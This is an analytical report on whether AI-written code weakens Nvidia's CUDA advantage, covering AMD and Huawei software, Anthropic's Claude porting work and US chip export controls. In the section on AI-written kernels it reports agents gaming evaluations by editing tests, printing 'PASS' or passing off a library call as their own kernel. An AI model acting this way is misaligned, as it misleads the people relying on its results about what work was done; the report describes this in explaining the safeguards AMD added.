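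Comparison with Nvidia is therefore more informative than the speed-ups. After its improvements, the MI355X reached 67 per cent of a B200's peak output on Kimi. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the B200 was still about five times as fast in late May at typical response speeds. SemiAnalysis attributes that gap to software, since the two chips have similar specified arithmetic and memory speeds, and expected AMD to close it within weeks. This explanation is mostly convincing, but the B200 also has more fast memory per compute unit and the dedicated copying hardware, which both make high utilisation easier to reach. The main version of SGLang, the serving program used in the test, couldn't run the model on either maker's newest chips at launch, so Nvidia's customers had to wait too.

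The gap was wider when many chips worked together. Large services often use one group of chips to read users' prompts and another to write the answers, because reading depends more on arithmetic and writing more on memory speed. They also spread a model's weights over dozens of chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, was 4.7 to 5.3 times as fast per chip on Kimi as the MI355X. Most tests ran the MI355X in groups of four or eight. AMD had software for splitting reading from writing and had used it with an older DeepSeek model, but by late May no one had adapted it for V4-Pro in the benchmark. Better software would close part of the gap, but the rest comes from hardware, because each MI355X has fast direct links to only seven other chips.

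In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test based on coding agents, which make many requests in a row and may work with a million tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports strong results for Nvidia on many leading models and for AMD on some. The test mostly uses the public versions of serving programs, so it measures what an ordinary customer would get. This matters for AMD because most of its V4-Pro improvements were at first available only in a separate version of SGLang, and the main version was about ten times slower. Developers had already used AgentX to guide more than 70 improvements to open-source software, which help Nvidia's customers as well as AMD's. Google's TPUs and AMD's 72-chip rack were due to be added to the test later in the year.

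### Where developers are still locked in

More of the remaining lock-in lies in the libraries of tuned kernels than in the CUDA language, which accounts for little of it. Each chip maker has to keep extending its library as model designs change. AMD's deficit in matrix multiplication is partly due to hardware, but Zhang and colleagues also blame its relatively immature library, especially for unusual matrix shapes. Keeping a library current takes a lot of work. Amazon's release notes (AWS, 2026) list 52 new kernels between July and October, many of them for particular models from DeepSeek and other developers. The October release also served one OpenAI model up to 2.5 times as fast as the August release, so the earlier software had left much of Amazon's Trainium chip unused as well.

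Communication between chips needs its own tuning, which a compiler like Triton's doesn't provide because it works on one chip's kernels. Meta found that RCCL, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL library, was half as fast as NCCL at first. One cause was a method that sends data in 128-byte blocks, which were split in two because AMD's chips move data in 64-byte lines. Meta's team designed a 64-byte block, with 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes to signal its arrival, and this doubled the speed of two common exchanges. With this and other changes, RCCL came within 10 to 15 per cent of NCCL.

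Testing may be the hardest part to speed up. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without crashing, and the risk grows with the size of the cluster. Meta repeats selected calculations and compares the results across the chips in a machine to find the faulty one. Its checks caught more than twice as many such errors as AMD's own tool. Meta also trained dozens of models on both AMD and Nvidia chips and found that training error differed by at most 0.3 per cent between the two. A developer with no Nvidia chips can't make that comparison. Software updates require more testing. In October, AWS changed the default 8-bit format in two of its matrix kernels and warned that results would change without any error message.

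Chip makers and their largest customers now pay for most of this work. Meta has contributed its improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, so a small company can use them on AMD's chips without repeating the work. The maker of a new chip can adopt PyTorch and Triton for free, but it must still write a backend, tune the libraries, connect thousands of chips and find the errors. It must then repeat much of that work for each new model design.

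## When AI writes the port

Porting has been expensive because it takes skilled engineers months, but AI systems can now do much of the work. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, said one engineer had got a model running on AMD's chips in a weekend. In November it told investors that Claude had cut a job of this kind from as much as 12 months to about three days.

### What is left of the switching cost

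The cost of switching to another maker's chips has three parts: the labour of porting the software, the time the new chips sit idle until the port is ready, and the performance lost if the port runs slowly. Suppose a company pays $300 million for 10,000 chips that will last five years. Thirty engineers, each costing $40,000 a month, take nine months to port its software while the chips sit idle. The chips then do 20 per cent less work than they would with well-tuned software. Suppose instead that an AI system produces a port of the same quality in three days.

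| Cost | Thirty engineers, nine months | AI system, three days |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $11 million | Under $1 million (assumed) |
| Idle chips | $45 million | $0.5 million |
| Lost performance | $51 million | $60 million |
| Total | $107 million | About $61 million |

The AI system removes nearly all the labour and delay, but more than half of the total cost remains because the ported software runs no faster. Lost performance rises because the slow software is in use for nine months longer. A company can avoid much of the delay without AI by porting on a few early chips before the main order arrives. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can make the ported software fast as well as functional.

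### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

At an AMD conference in July, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, described the weekend. An engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips, told it to get the machine running and went home, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Brown said the team ended up with a graph of its leading model's performance "going up and up and up over the weekend". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that the team had expected a big project.

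Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) give a slightly different account in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They write that Brown ran Claude personally, and that Claude got Anthropic's internal inference stack working. An inference stack is the software that runs finished models for users.

The November claim comes from presentations that Anthropic began giving to investors around 10 November, before its stock market listing (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*). According to *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (快科技, 2026), a model called Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one internal Anthropic model to a usable speed on the MI355X. It ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, with little human help. Anthropic put the time for traditional methods at 6 to 12 months. A note in the presentation limited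 the claim to prompt processing for that one model, so it does not cover training, the rest of inference or full performance tuning. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) describes the same limited scope.

Brown and the investor presentation were probably describing the same work. Both accounts involve the same chip and a similar timeframe, since Friday to Monday is about three days. But 快科技 mentions Anthropic's July partnership with AMD without connecting the two accounts, and the accounts differ in scope. Shan and colleagues describe a whole inference stack, while the November claim covers one step for one model. The narrower claim is safer to rely on because a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors.

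Prompt processing is the step in which the model reads the user's prompt. Writing the answer needs different kernels, but a port of the reading step alone can still be useful because large services often run the two steps on separate groups of chips. The AMD chips would have to pass their intermediate results to the chips that write the answers. Shan and colleagues estimate that these results total about 290 megabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens on one DeepSeek model.

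The reports give no figure for the speed that Anthropic called usable, and a first working version can be much slower than a tuned one. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tuning MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, on the same type of AMD chip. With 4-bit numbers and 128 simultaneous requests, each chip's output rose from 212 tokens per second in the first version to 944 after tuning, although part of the gain came from running each copy of the model on two chips instead of four.

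The 12-month figure is also only an estimate of how long people usually need, and no human team did the same job for comparison. In October 2025, Lattner's company, Modular (2025), described tuning its software for the MI355 in 14 days. That software served a model on the new chip as soon as the engineers installed it, so they could immediately start making it faster. A company with little code for AMD's chips would need much longer. It isn't clear how much Anthropic had, though AMD mentioned Anthropic's "existing use" of the MI355X when it announced their partnership.

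Still, the claim that Claude wrote almost all the kernels is believable. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

### How an AI system ports a kernel

An AI system ports a kernel by trial and error, much as an engineer does. It starts from the existing kernel, or from a plain PyTorch version of the operation, and writes a version for the new chip. If the code doesn't compile, the system uses the error messages to correct it. It then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Once they match, it times the new kernel with a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of the chip are busy or idle. It then revises the code and repeats the tests.

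For example, the comparison would immediately show that a sum written for Nvidia's groups of 32 threads gives two half-totals on an MI355X. Once the total is right, the profiler might show that the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. The system could then try fetching the data earlier and keep the change if the kernel gets faster.

This method works only if it has a trustworthy result to compare against. Existing CUDA code can supply one, so the large body of software written for Nvidia's chips also helps AI systems move away from them. A developer without Nvidia chips can calculate the right answers on an ordinary processor, but slowly.

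Testing kernels one at a time can miss errors that appear only when the whole model is running. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in one of AMD's 4-bit kernels, which used memory without first clearing it. With few simultaneous requests, a DeepSeek model wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD corrected the fault in June. In July the same model still scored about 80 per cent with exactly 64 simultaneous requests, compared with about 94 per cent at every other load, so an AI system that never tested 64 requests would have missed the problem.

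The AI system also has to learn how the chip behaves. AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so Claude can look up why the compiler rejected a piece of code and study kernels that already work. Shan and colleagues think this puts AMD in a good position as AI systems take over more of the programming. An AI system would have to rely much more on experiment if the compiler were closed and the documentation poor.

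### Chips for testing

An AI system has to run its kernels on the new chip to measure their speed, and this has become a problem for AMD. According to Shan and colleagues, an engineer working on models spread over several machines used to need a couple of machines for testing. Now that engineer may run dozens of AI agents at once, and each agent needs chips. If 100 engineers have two eight-chip machines each, they use 1,600 chips in total. If each engineer runs 24 agents with one of these machines per agent, the total rises to 19,200.

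AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers in July and planned to add 6,000 more chips later in the year. Shan and colleagues expected AMD's developers to still have less than a tenth of what Nvidia's developers have. AMD's managers had also taken machines away from the team that adapts vLLM, the model-serving program, to AMD chips. vLLM's developers accept a change only after it passes a set of mandatory tests on Nvidia chips, and the team had been trying to match at least 90 per cent of those tests on AMD chips. After losing the machines, the team fell much further short of that target.

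New chips require more testing. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next generation, including the MI455X, which has a different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64. Claude's kernels for the MI355X will therefore need at least new tests, and many will probably need rewriting. AMD's developers had proposed well over a hundred changes to two of its libraries for the MI455X since the spring, and had closed about a quarter without adopting them. But the MI455X has more in common with Nvidia's H100 than the MI355X does, including the size of its thread groups and a dedicated unit for copying data, which may make CUDA kernels easier to translate.

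A shortage of test chips is unlikely to prevent a small port, since Anthropic needed only one rack. But some faults in large services and training runs appear only on clusters of similar size. A company with few chips would have to divert many of them from other work to find these faults.

### How well AI-written kernels perform

In 2025 the HPCTransCompile study tested language models on a fairly simple translation task, turning CUDA kernels into code for ordinary processors. By 2026 AMD had developed GEAK, an AI agent that tunes kernels for its GPUs within larger software projects. According to AMD's *GEAK V3*, the agent plans its work, finds the project's tests, edits several files if necessary and draws on a database of expert knowledge. AMD reports gains for kernels written in HIP, Triton and FlyDSL, on both data-centre and gaming chips.

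AMD also uses GEAK to speed up whole services, through a program called Hyperloom. It finds the kernels that slow a service down, has GEAK rewrite them, and accepts a new version only if the entire service gets faster. Shan and colleagues report that rewriting one kind of 8-bit matrix multiplication made a model on the MI355X about 21.8 per cent faster overall. Another kind, used in models that send each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks, improved by about 10 per cent at best. These results show that AI-written kernels can beat good existing ones, but they don't show how often GEAK fails. AMD's AgentKernelArena could help measure that, because it gives GEAK, Claude Code and other agents the same tasks and scores them the same way.

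Some of the apparent gains were false, and the agents caused some of the errors. An agent told to make a kernel pass a test may change the test instead, or write a program that just prints "PASS". It may also call a fast library function that AMD has already tuned and present the result as its own kernel. AMD had to add protections against all of these. GEAK also had an ordinary bug that made it score the original kernel instead of the agent's version.

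At SemiAnalysis, a team of "2.5 engineers" uses Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to get new models running for the company's benchmark. An agent downloads the published setup, starts tests on the chips, and looks for the cause when something fails. It often repairs the serving software with some guidance from the engineers. Shan and colleagues say that a team of this size could not have worked so fast three to six months earlier. They think the agents' persistence may matter more than their intelligence.

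### Does CUDA still matter?

After Brown's talk, the analyst Austin Lyons said the era of the "CUDA moat", Nvidia's lasting advantage from its software, was over. 李 argues that this advantage came mainly from the cost of the engineers needed to leave CUDA, and that AI systems can now replace those engineers. In *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), IT之家 says it is too early to declare the moat gone. Many developers still build on CUDA and its libraries, and Nvidia gives universities free chips and training. It has also closely integrated NCCL, its library for communication between chips, with its own networking hardware.

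Both companies behind the main example gain if people believe it. Anthropic sells Claude and made its claim while selling shares. It also buys huge numbers of chips, and can bargain harder with Nvidia if switching looks easy. AMD sells the alternative chips and in July pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. About half of that was to buy shares alongside the stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Anthropic's planned deployment is better evidence than its presentation, because filling data centres with chips it couldn't use well would be very costly. But the first gigawatt is not due until the first half of 2027.

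AMD's actions suggest that it still considers software important. In February it published a technical article, "Speed is the Moat", which reported that its tuned kernels made models run 8 to 20 per cent faster on a single machine. In July it launched ROCm.ai, a set of tools that help AI agents write and tune code for its chips. It also plans to use Claude to speed up ROCm's development. If CUDA no longer gave Nvidia an advantage, AMD would have less reason to do this.

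Nvidia can use AI systems to improve its software too. SemiAnalysis used AI agents to repair a DeepSeek-V4 kernel in TensorRT, Nvidia's library for running models. Nvidia's much larger test clusters also let it run more agents at once. AMD writes that it took the lead on MiniMax M3 within days of the model's release, but that "NVIDIA caught up fast". That early lead came from comparing 4-bit numbers on AMD's chips with 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's, which favoured AMD. AMD does not credit AI with Nvidia's recovery, so the case shows only that an early software lead can disappear quickly.

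AMD probably has more to gain, because its software often uses less of what its chips can do. Nvidia has also had more engineers, but AI agents make that advantage less important. Shan and colleagues now give AMD a "great chance of success", after once giving it none, but they expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing massively as the market expands.

AI-written code will have more trouble closing the gap for services that run on many chips together. Part of the lead that SemiAnalysis measured for Nvidia's 72-chip rack comes from better connections between the chips, which software cannot change. AMD's software for splitting models across machines often works for one model and fails for another. Five or six engineers do most of the work on MoRI, AMD's library for moving data between machines. AI agents could add a lot of labour, but they would need many connected machines to test their code,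 which AMD's developers are especially short of.

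## Export controls: what the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export controls on AI chips. It sets the thresholds by a chip's speed and size, regardless of who made the chip or what software it runs. The controls do not mention CUDA. A control that relied on developers' need for CUDA would become much weaker if AI systems made porting easy.

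### The thresholds

The main entry for AI chips on BIS's list of restricted goods, software and technology has the number 3A090. It covers GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and custom chips alike, according to the government's online text, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

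The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

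Exporters must use a chip's theoretical peak speed, and if different number formats give different results, they must use the highest. AMD's MI355X, for example, runs 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, so its TPP is one and a half times the 4-bit result. BIS ignores the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

BIS also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.) A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table:

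| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under the entry only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. These thresholds were in force in August 2026, and BIS's November rule on data centres appears not to have changed them.

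Chip designers have repeatedly worked around the thresholds. The first version of the rules, from October 2022, applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS replaced those criteria with simpler ones (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. The chip's large area, about 814 square millimetres, keeps its density at 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

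TPP does not measure memory speed, which made the H20 attractive. The chip fetches data from memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100, which helps language models write answers quickly. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory-speed limit for China. BIS now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6.5 terabytes per second; otherwise it presumes refusal. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under both limits.

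### Counting in H100-equivalents

To express chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents, analysts compare their peak speeds in the same number format:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak performance per chip ÷ peak performance of an H100

The table uses 16-bit speeds from the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
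| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 1.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 6,016 | 0.38 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 |

A company with 1,000 MI300Xs and 1,000 Ascend 910Bs therefore has about 1,700 H100-equivalents. All the chips here except the H20 exceed the 4,800 threshold, and the MI300X exceeds it by more than the H100 does.

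Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent includes utilisation. If a new compiler doubles the utilisation of an Ascend 910B, the chip's TPP stays at 6,016 because its peak performance hasn't changed. Nobody can therefore use software to bring a chip under the threshold, but BIS's measure also doesn't include the extra useful work that better software gets from chips a restricted buyer already has.

### Controls on machines, memory and factories

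Other rules restrict the machines used to make chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. For the older deep-ultraviolet machines, the American list sets thresholds of 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres for *overlay*, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up one layer of the pattern with the layer below.

The list also covers software for these machines, including programs that let certain lithography machines process over 1 per cent more silicon wafers per hour. It has no comparable entry for software that makes an AI chip more productive.

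Part c of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A typical stack of HBM3, the type used with the H100, delivers about 820 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. Memory already packaged with a processor doesn't count separately if the package mainly does processing. Huawei therefore can't order HBM on its own from the main suppliers without a licence, but a Chinese buyer can receive it as part of an AI chip that BIS allows the maker to sell.

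BIS can regulate foreign factories through its *foreign direct product rule*. American export law wouldn't normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, but this rule can extend it to such chips. The chip must meet the performance thresholds, and the factory must rely on certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced factory does. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

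In late 2024, analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures*, which placed stricter duties on chip factories. A factory outside China must now presume that any processor it makes with 16-nanometre or finer technology is a restricted data-centre chip. An approved or authorised designer can rebut this presumption with a data sheet. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises to 35 billion in 2027 for chips without HBM. Either company can estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the manufacturing process's transistor density. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion at about 333 square millimetres, less than half the area of an H100.

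In November 2026 BIS gave some designers fewer ways to avoid this presumption for their chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese start-up with a perfect translator for CUDA programs would still face all these obstacles to getting a competitive chip made.

### CUDA and the export rules

BIS restricts software used to *develop* or *produce* the chips in 3A090. CUDA serves neither purpose, because programmers use it to run programs on a finished chip. A separate entry covers software for the *use* of some chipmaking machines. BIS could add a similar entry for AI chips but has not.

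CUDA's classification is less clear. Customers can look up individual products on Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page, but Nvidia says the results are only informational. It has classified at least one CUDA-based product, for mobile networks, as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to American export rules but not on the control list. Some packages may instead fall under the entries for encryption software. None of the entries for AI chips or their software mentions CUDA, and ordinary developers in China have long been able to download it.

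Even EAR99 software needs a licence for some recipients. Huawei has been on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations since 2019, so Nvidia would need a licence to supply it with CUDA. The export rules generally don't cover software that anyone may freely copy and pass on. That exemption should cover most open-source porting tools, including HIPIFY and Triton. An attempt to restrict them now would probably fail, as the attempt to restrict RSA did.

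At least one American proposal was broad enough to include CUDA. In October 2025, during a trade dispute with China, President Trump threatened export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, but the two countries reached a truce and he did not impose them. A control on CUDA alone would mainly affect Chinese companies that already own Nvidia chips. They could keep using the versions they have, but losing updates would give them a strong reason to move to Huawei. BIS has also retreated from restricting the export of some models' weights. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have done so, but the agency never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

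### Using Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made with American equipment, which would have required a licence. General Prohibition 10 of the American export rules forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know that someone broke those rules in making or supplying it. A company that runs a model on one of these chips, even outside the United States, could therefore face American penalties.

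BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, then changed this to a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance. American officials can do little about a Chinese company that uses Ascends in China, but a bank or cloud company with business in the United States has good reason to avoid them.

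The guidance also makes porting riskier outside China, because engineers need to run a kernel on an Ascend to test it, and that counts as using the chip. Western companies may leave this work to Huawei and its Chinese customers. The guidance does not stop DeepSeek from writing its own Ascend kernels in China.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Beijing could run CUDA on H100s in a Malaysian data centre without receiving the chips or the software.

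BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that provide it to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, whoever changes the chips' use needs the licence. Centres that already served them have 90 days to get one.

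The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s or 574 MI300Xs, so switching from Nvidia to AMD does not increase the total performance a customer can rent. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly half a per cent of the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. Companies can still rent enough for small training runs, but a leading developer would need a provider with a licence.

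A developer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one system, so combining the sites for one training run would probably put the developer over the limit. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems. This exemption depends on what the chips run, so providers will have to tell permitted recommendation models from restricted language models on the same hardware.

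The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chips for companies headquartered in China already needed a licence, whatever the destination, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May.

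The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would put controls on remote access into law, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). A bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law. A law would be harder to reverse than BIS's rule, which a later administration could withdraw as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Where translation makes a difference

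Converting CUDA programs to HIP so that they run on AMD's MI300X doesn't get a Chinese developer around the control, because that chip, with a TPP of 20,912, needs a licence just as the H100 does. Translation may help a little if BIS grants licences. Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of each product to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, so a buyer that can use AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200 can draw on two quotas instead of one. Translation also gives buyers of smuggled chips a wider choice.

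Suppose the developer buys many chips just below the thresholds. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside 3A090 if its density is below 3.2, so it needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon. The developer would need about 6.6 of these chips to match the TPP of one H100, with about six times as much silicon in total. Translation doesn't reduce the number of chips or the amount of silicon needed. It helps only if a company other than Nvidia makes the chips, because Nvidia's already run CUDA.

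The density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, so ten of those could match an H100 without using more silicon. But each would need its own memory and connections, and communication between so many chips would slow a large training run. They would be more useful for running small models, because each chip could serve customers independently.

Translation has the largest effect on chips designed and made in China. The Ascend 910B's TPP is above the threshold, but Huawei can sell it to another Chinese company without exporting anything, and American officials cannot realistically enforce their guidance in China. The controls that still limit Huawei cover chipmaking machines, memory and foreign factories, and they restrict how many chips it can make and how fast they are. Huawei's poor software has added to the effect of the American rules, although none of them was written to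 keep it poor, and translation could remove that added effect.

A good port could also affect American licensing decisions. Under its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some exports to supercomputers and chip factories case by case if a foreign product not subject to the licence requirement "performs the same function". An exporter could argue that Huawei's Ascend chip, with good software, now does the same job as the chip it wants to export. BIS could answer that the Ascend is subject to American rules too, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make it.

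## Usable compute in China: what better software can and cannot add

If better software can make up for American export controls on AI chips anywhere, it should be at Huawei. Huawei can sell its Ascend chips to other Chinese companies without an American licence, and poor software has long held those chips back. The software improved a great deal in 2026, but Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, which limits how much any software can add.

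### CANN and the complaints about it

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) does the same job for Ascend chips as CUDA for Nvidia's. Programmers can write kernels for it in Ascend C, a low-level language. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, but PyTorch users can reach CANN through an adapter, torch_npu. The adapter uses the same extension point as Amazon's TorchNeuron and is separate from PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against it, and an update to PyTorch can break it. Developers can also train a model on Nvidia's chips, export it to the standard ONNX file format, and run it on an Ascend chip, although some operations don't export cleanly.

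In 2025, McMahon collected complaints about Huawei's CANN software in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*. A Huawei researcher told the Financial Times that it made the chips "difficult and unstable to use". An intern at a company short of computing power, where interns could use only the Ascend 910B, called six months of work on it "a road full of pitfalls". The intern could rarely find solutions online and sometimes needed help from Huawei's engineers. Another developer wrote in 2024 that no public model would run on the platform until Huawei had optimised it. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Blablová and Rahman's report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

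DeepSeek had the most serious known failure. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has since published the source code of many CANN components, so outside developers can fix faults. It is also connecting Ascend to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, and has committed tens of thousands of chips to building a developer community.

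Huawei also changed the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, and the programmer has to arrange the work to fit. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, also supports CUDA's approach of writing code for a single thread. This takes up silicon that Huawei could have used for arithmetic, and the 950 already has about 40 per cent less processor silicon than the Ascend 910C. Huawei evidently thought easier programming was worth the loss. The 950 also handles the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses in training. The 910C does not, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip.

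### Large training runs on Chinese chips

The best measurement of Ascend's utilisation is in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team. The team trained a language model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached 30.0 per cent of the chips' peak speed, up from 18.9 per cent with an earlier version of the software on about 4,000 chips. Better software therefore made each chip do about 60 per cent more work.

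Much of the gain came from more efficient communication between chips. The model sends each token to a few of its 256 "expert" sub-networks, which sit on different chips, so the chips must keep exchanging data. The team separated the traffic between machines from the faster traffic inside each machine, and scheduled most of both to run while the chips were calculating. It freed memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by moving others temporarily to the host computer. It also predicted which experts would be busiest and moved them to even out the load.

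The team also designed the model to suit the chip. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to the speed of their memory and connections, which favours models with wide layers. The team simulated about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B and chose one of the widest. A developer who ports a model designed for Nvidia's chips might get less than 30 per cent.

The same simulation estimated that a training step would have taken 15.5 seconds, instead of the actual 17.2, if the chips had shared the work perfectly and communication had delayed them no more than necessary. That would have raised utilisation only to about 33 per cent. To go much further, Huawei would have needed faster kernels, a better way of dividing the work, or better hardware.

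Some of that may have followed quickly. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), which describes a smaller Huawei model, reports a relative increase of 35 per cent in utilisation after the team refined these methods. The same increase would take Pangu Ultra MoE to about 40 per cent utilisation, which would be good on Nvidia's chips. But the smaller model needs less communication between chips, so the larger one might not gain as much.

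Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, used a much larger cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026) infers in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that they were Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or similar chips.

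LongCat uses about 48 billion of its weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham assumes Huawei's figure of 30 per cent utilisation, allows for time lost to failures, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It has not published its utilisation or how much time it lost to failures, so the run is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can train a model of this size than that they can do so efficiently.

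LongCat performs well below the leading models, but its training run on 50,000 chips makes it implausible that software still prevents Chinese companies from training large models on Chinese hardware.

### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

DeepSeek has published more software for Ascend chips than any other developer outside Huawei. When it released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026, it said it had optimised them for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. It may have used them only for the later stages, in which a model mostly generates answers and learns from their scores. Cunningham finds no good evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for the initial training, which takes far more computation.

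On 30 September, DeepSeek published a version of the TileLang language for Ascend, along with five libraries. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, lists them:

| Library | What it does |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Communication between chips |
| FlashMLA | Attention over long texts |
| TileKernels | Routine calculations and memory operations |
| DeepSelect | Picking out the data that a later step needs |

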